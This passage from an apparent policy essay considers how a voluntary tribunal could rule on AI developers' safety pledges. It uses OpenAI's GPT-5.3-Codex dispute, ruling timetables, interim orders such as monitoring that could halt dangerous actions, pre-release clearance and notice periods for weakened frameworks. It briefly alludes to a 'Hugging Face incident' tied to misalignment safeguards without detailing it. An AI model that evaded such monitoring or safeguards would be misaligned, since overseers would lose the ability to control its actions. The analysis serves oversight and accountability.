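Better records would make the auditor's work easier. In September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a "safety case", a comprehensive argument about risk supported by evidence. A panel could check each claim in such a document against the evidence cited for it. But the developer would choose that evidence, so the auditor would need to look beyond it.

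Models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A panel that took six months to arrange tests might be studying a model few people still used.

This matters less if the panel, like an advertising tribunal, judges the evidence the company had when it acted. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the panel would look at the tests available in early February, and a better test invented in August would not count against OpenAI. The panel would still need a rule that the developer must preserve the model and its logs as soon as a complaint arrives.

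### Rulings that come too late

Suppose the Midas Project had filed its complaint on February 10. NAD's fast track, which accepts only simple issues, would have produced a decision by about March 10. NAD's standard track can take 14 weeks, which would have meant a decision by about May 19. The PMCPA took an average of 52 weeks on cases from 2024, and at that pace the decision would arrive in February 2027.

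OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. On either of NAD's timetables, OpenAI would have had a ruling on its misalignment safeguards before then. Nobody can know whether that ruling would have prevented the incident, which involved later models, but a ruling in 2027 would come too late to do so.

A tribunal could order interim measures while it considered a case, as CAS can in anti-doping compliance cases. An AI panel might order them only if the allegation was serious, the potential harm would be hard to undo, and the measures were no broader than necessary. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it could have limited internal use of the model to a small group of OpenAI staff, or required monitoring that could stop a dangerous action before it took effect. Customers could have kept using the model.

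Even a limited order can be costly. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The panel probably could not compensate a developer it later cleared, so members of a voluntary tribunal might accept only short and narrow orders.

Another option is pre-release clearance, in which a developer must wait for approval before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a weakness in one such proposal: CAISI would have to evaluate each model but could not block its release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. A small private tribunal would have the same problem, and without a deadline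 it could delay a safe model for months.

Clearance just before release would also come too late for some pledges. OpenAI's disputed duty concerned its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, and one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased, so developers would need clearance before wide internal use. If someone later complained about a model the tribunal had cleared, different panellists should hear the case, because the original panellists would otherwise be judging their own decision.

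### Pledges that change before judgment

A developer can revise its framework while a complaint is pending, but the panel can still apply the version in force when the company acted. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that was the April 2025 version. The note in the system card might be evidence of what OpenAI meant, but the panel should not treat it as an amendment. Otherwise a developer could excuse any breach by publishing a new interpretation alongside the model.

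Identifying the right version of a pledge became harder once OpenAI had two frameworks. It was rewriting one of them by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Midas Project says the *Frontier Governance Framework* requires an assessment of loss of control but the *Preparedness Framework* does not. A tribunal could ask each member to register the pledges it agreed to be judged on, with their dates, and to say which would apply if two conflicted. If the member did not say, the panel could apply the stricter one.

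A framework can also allow a developer to lower its safeguards without any change to the text. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may do so if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. A panel could easily check for the public acknowledgement, but comparing OpenAI's protections with the competitor's would require evidence about both companies.

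A notice period would make it harder for a developer to weaken a pledge one day and rely on the new wording the next. Members could agree that any weaker version would take effect only 30 days after publication, which would give employees and customers time to object. A stricter version could take effect immediately.
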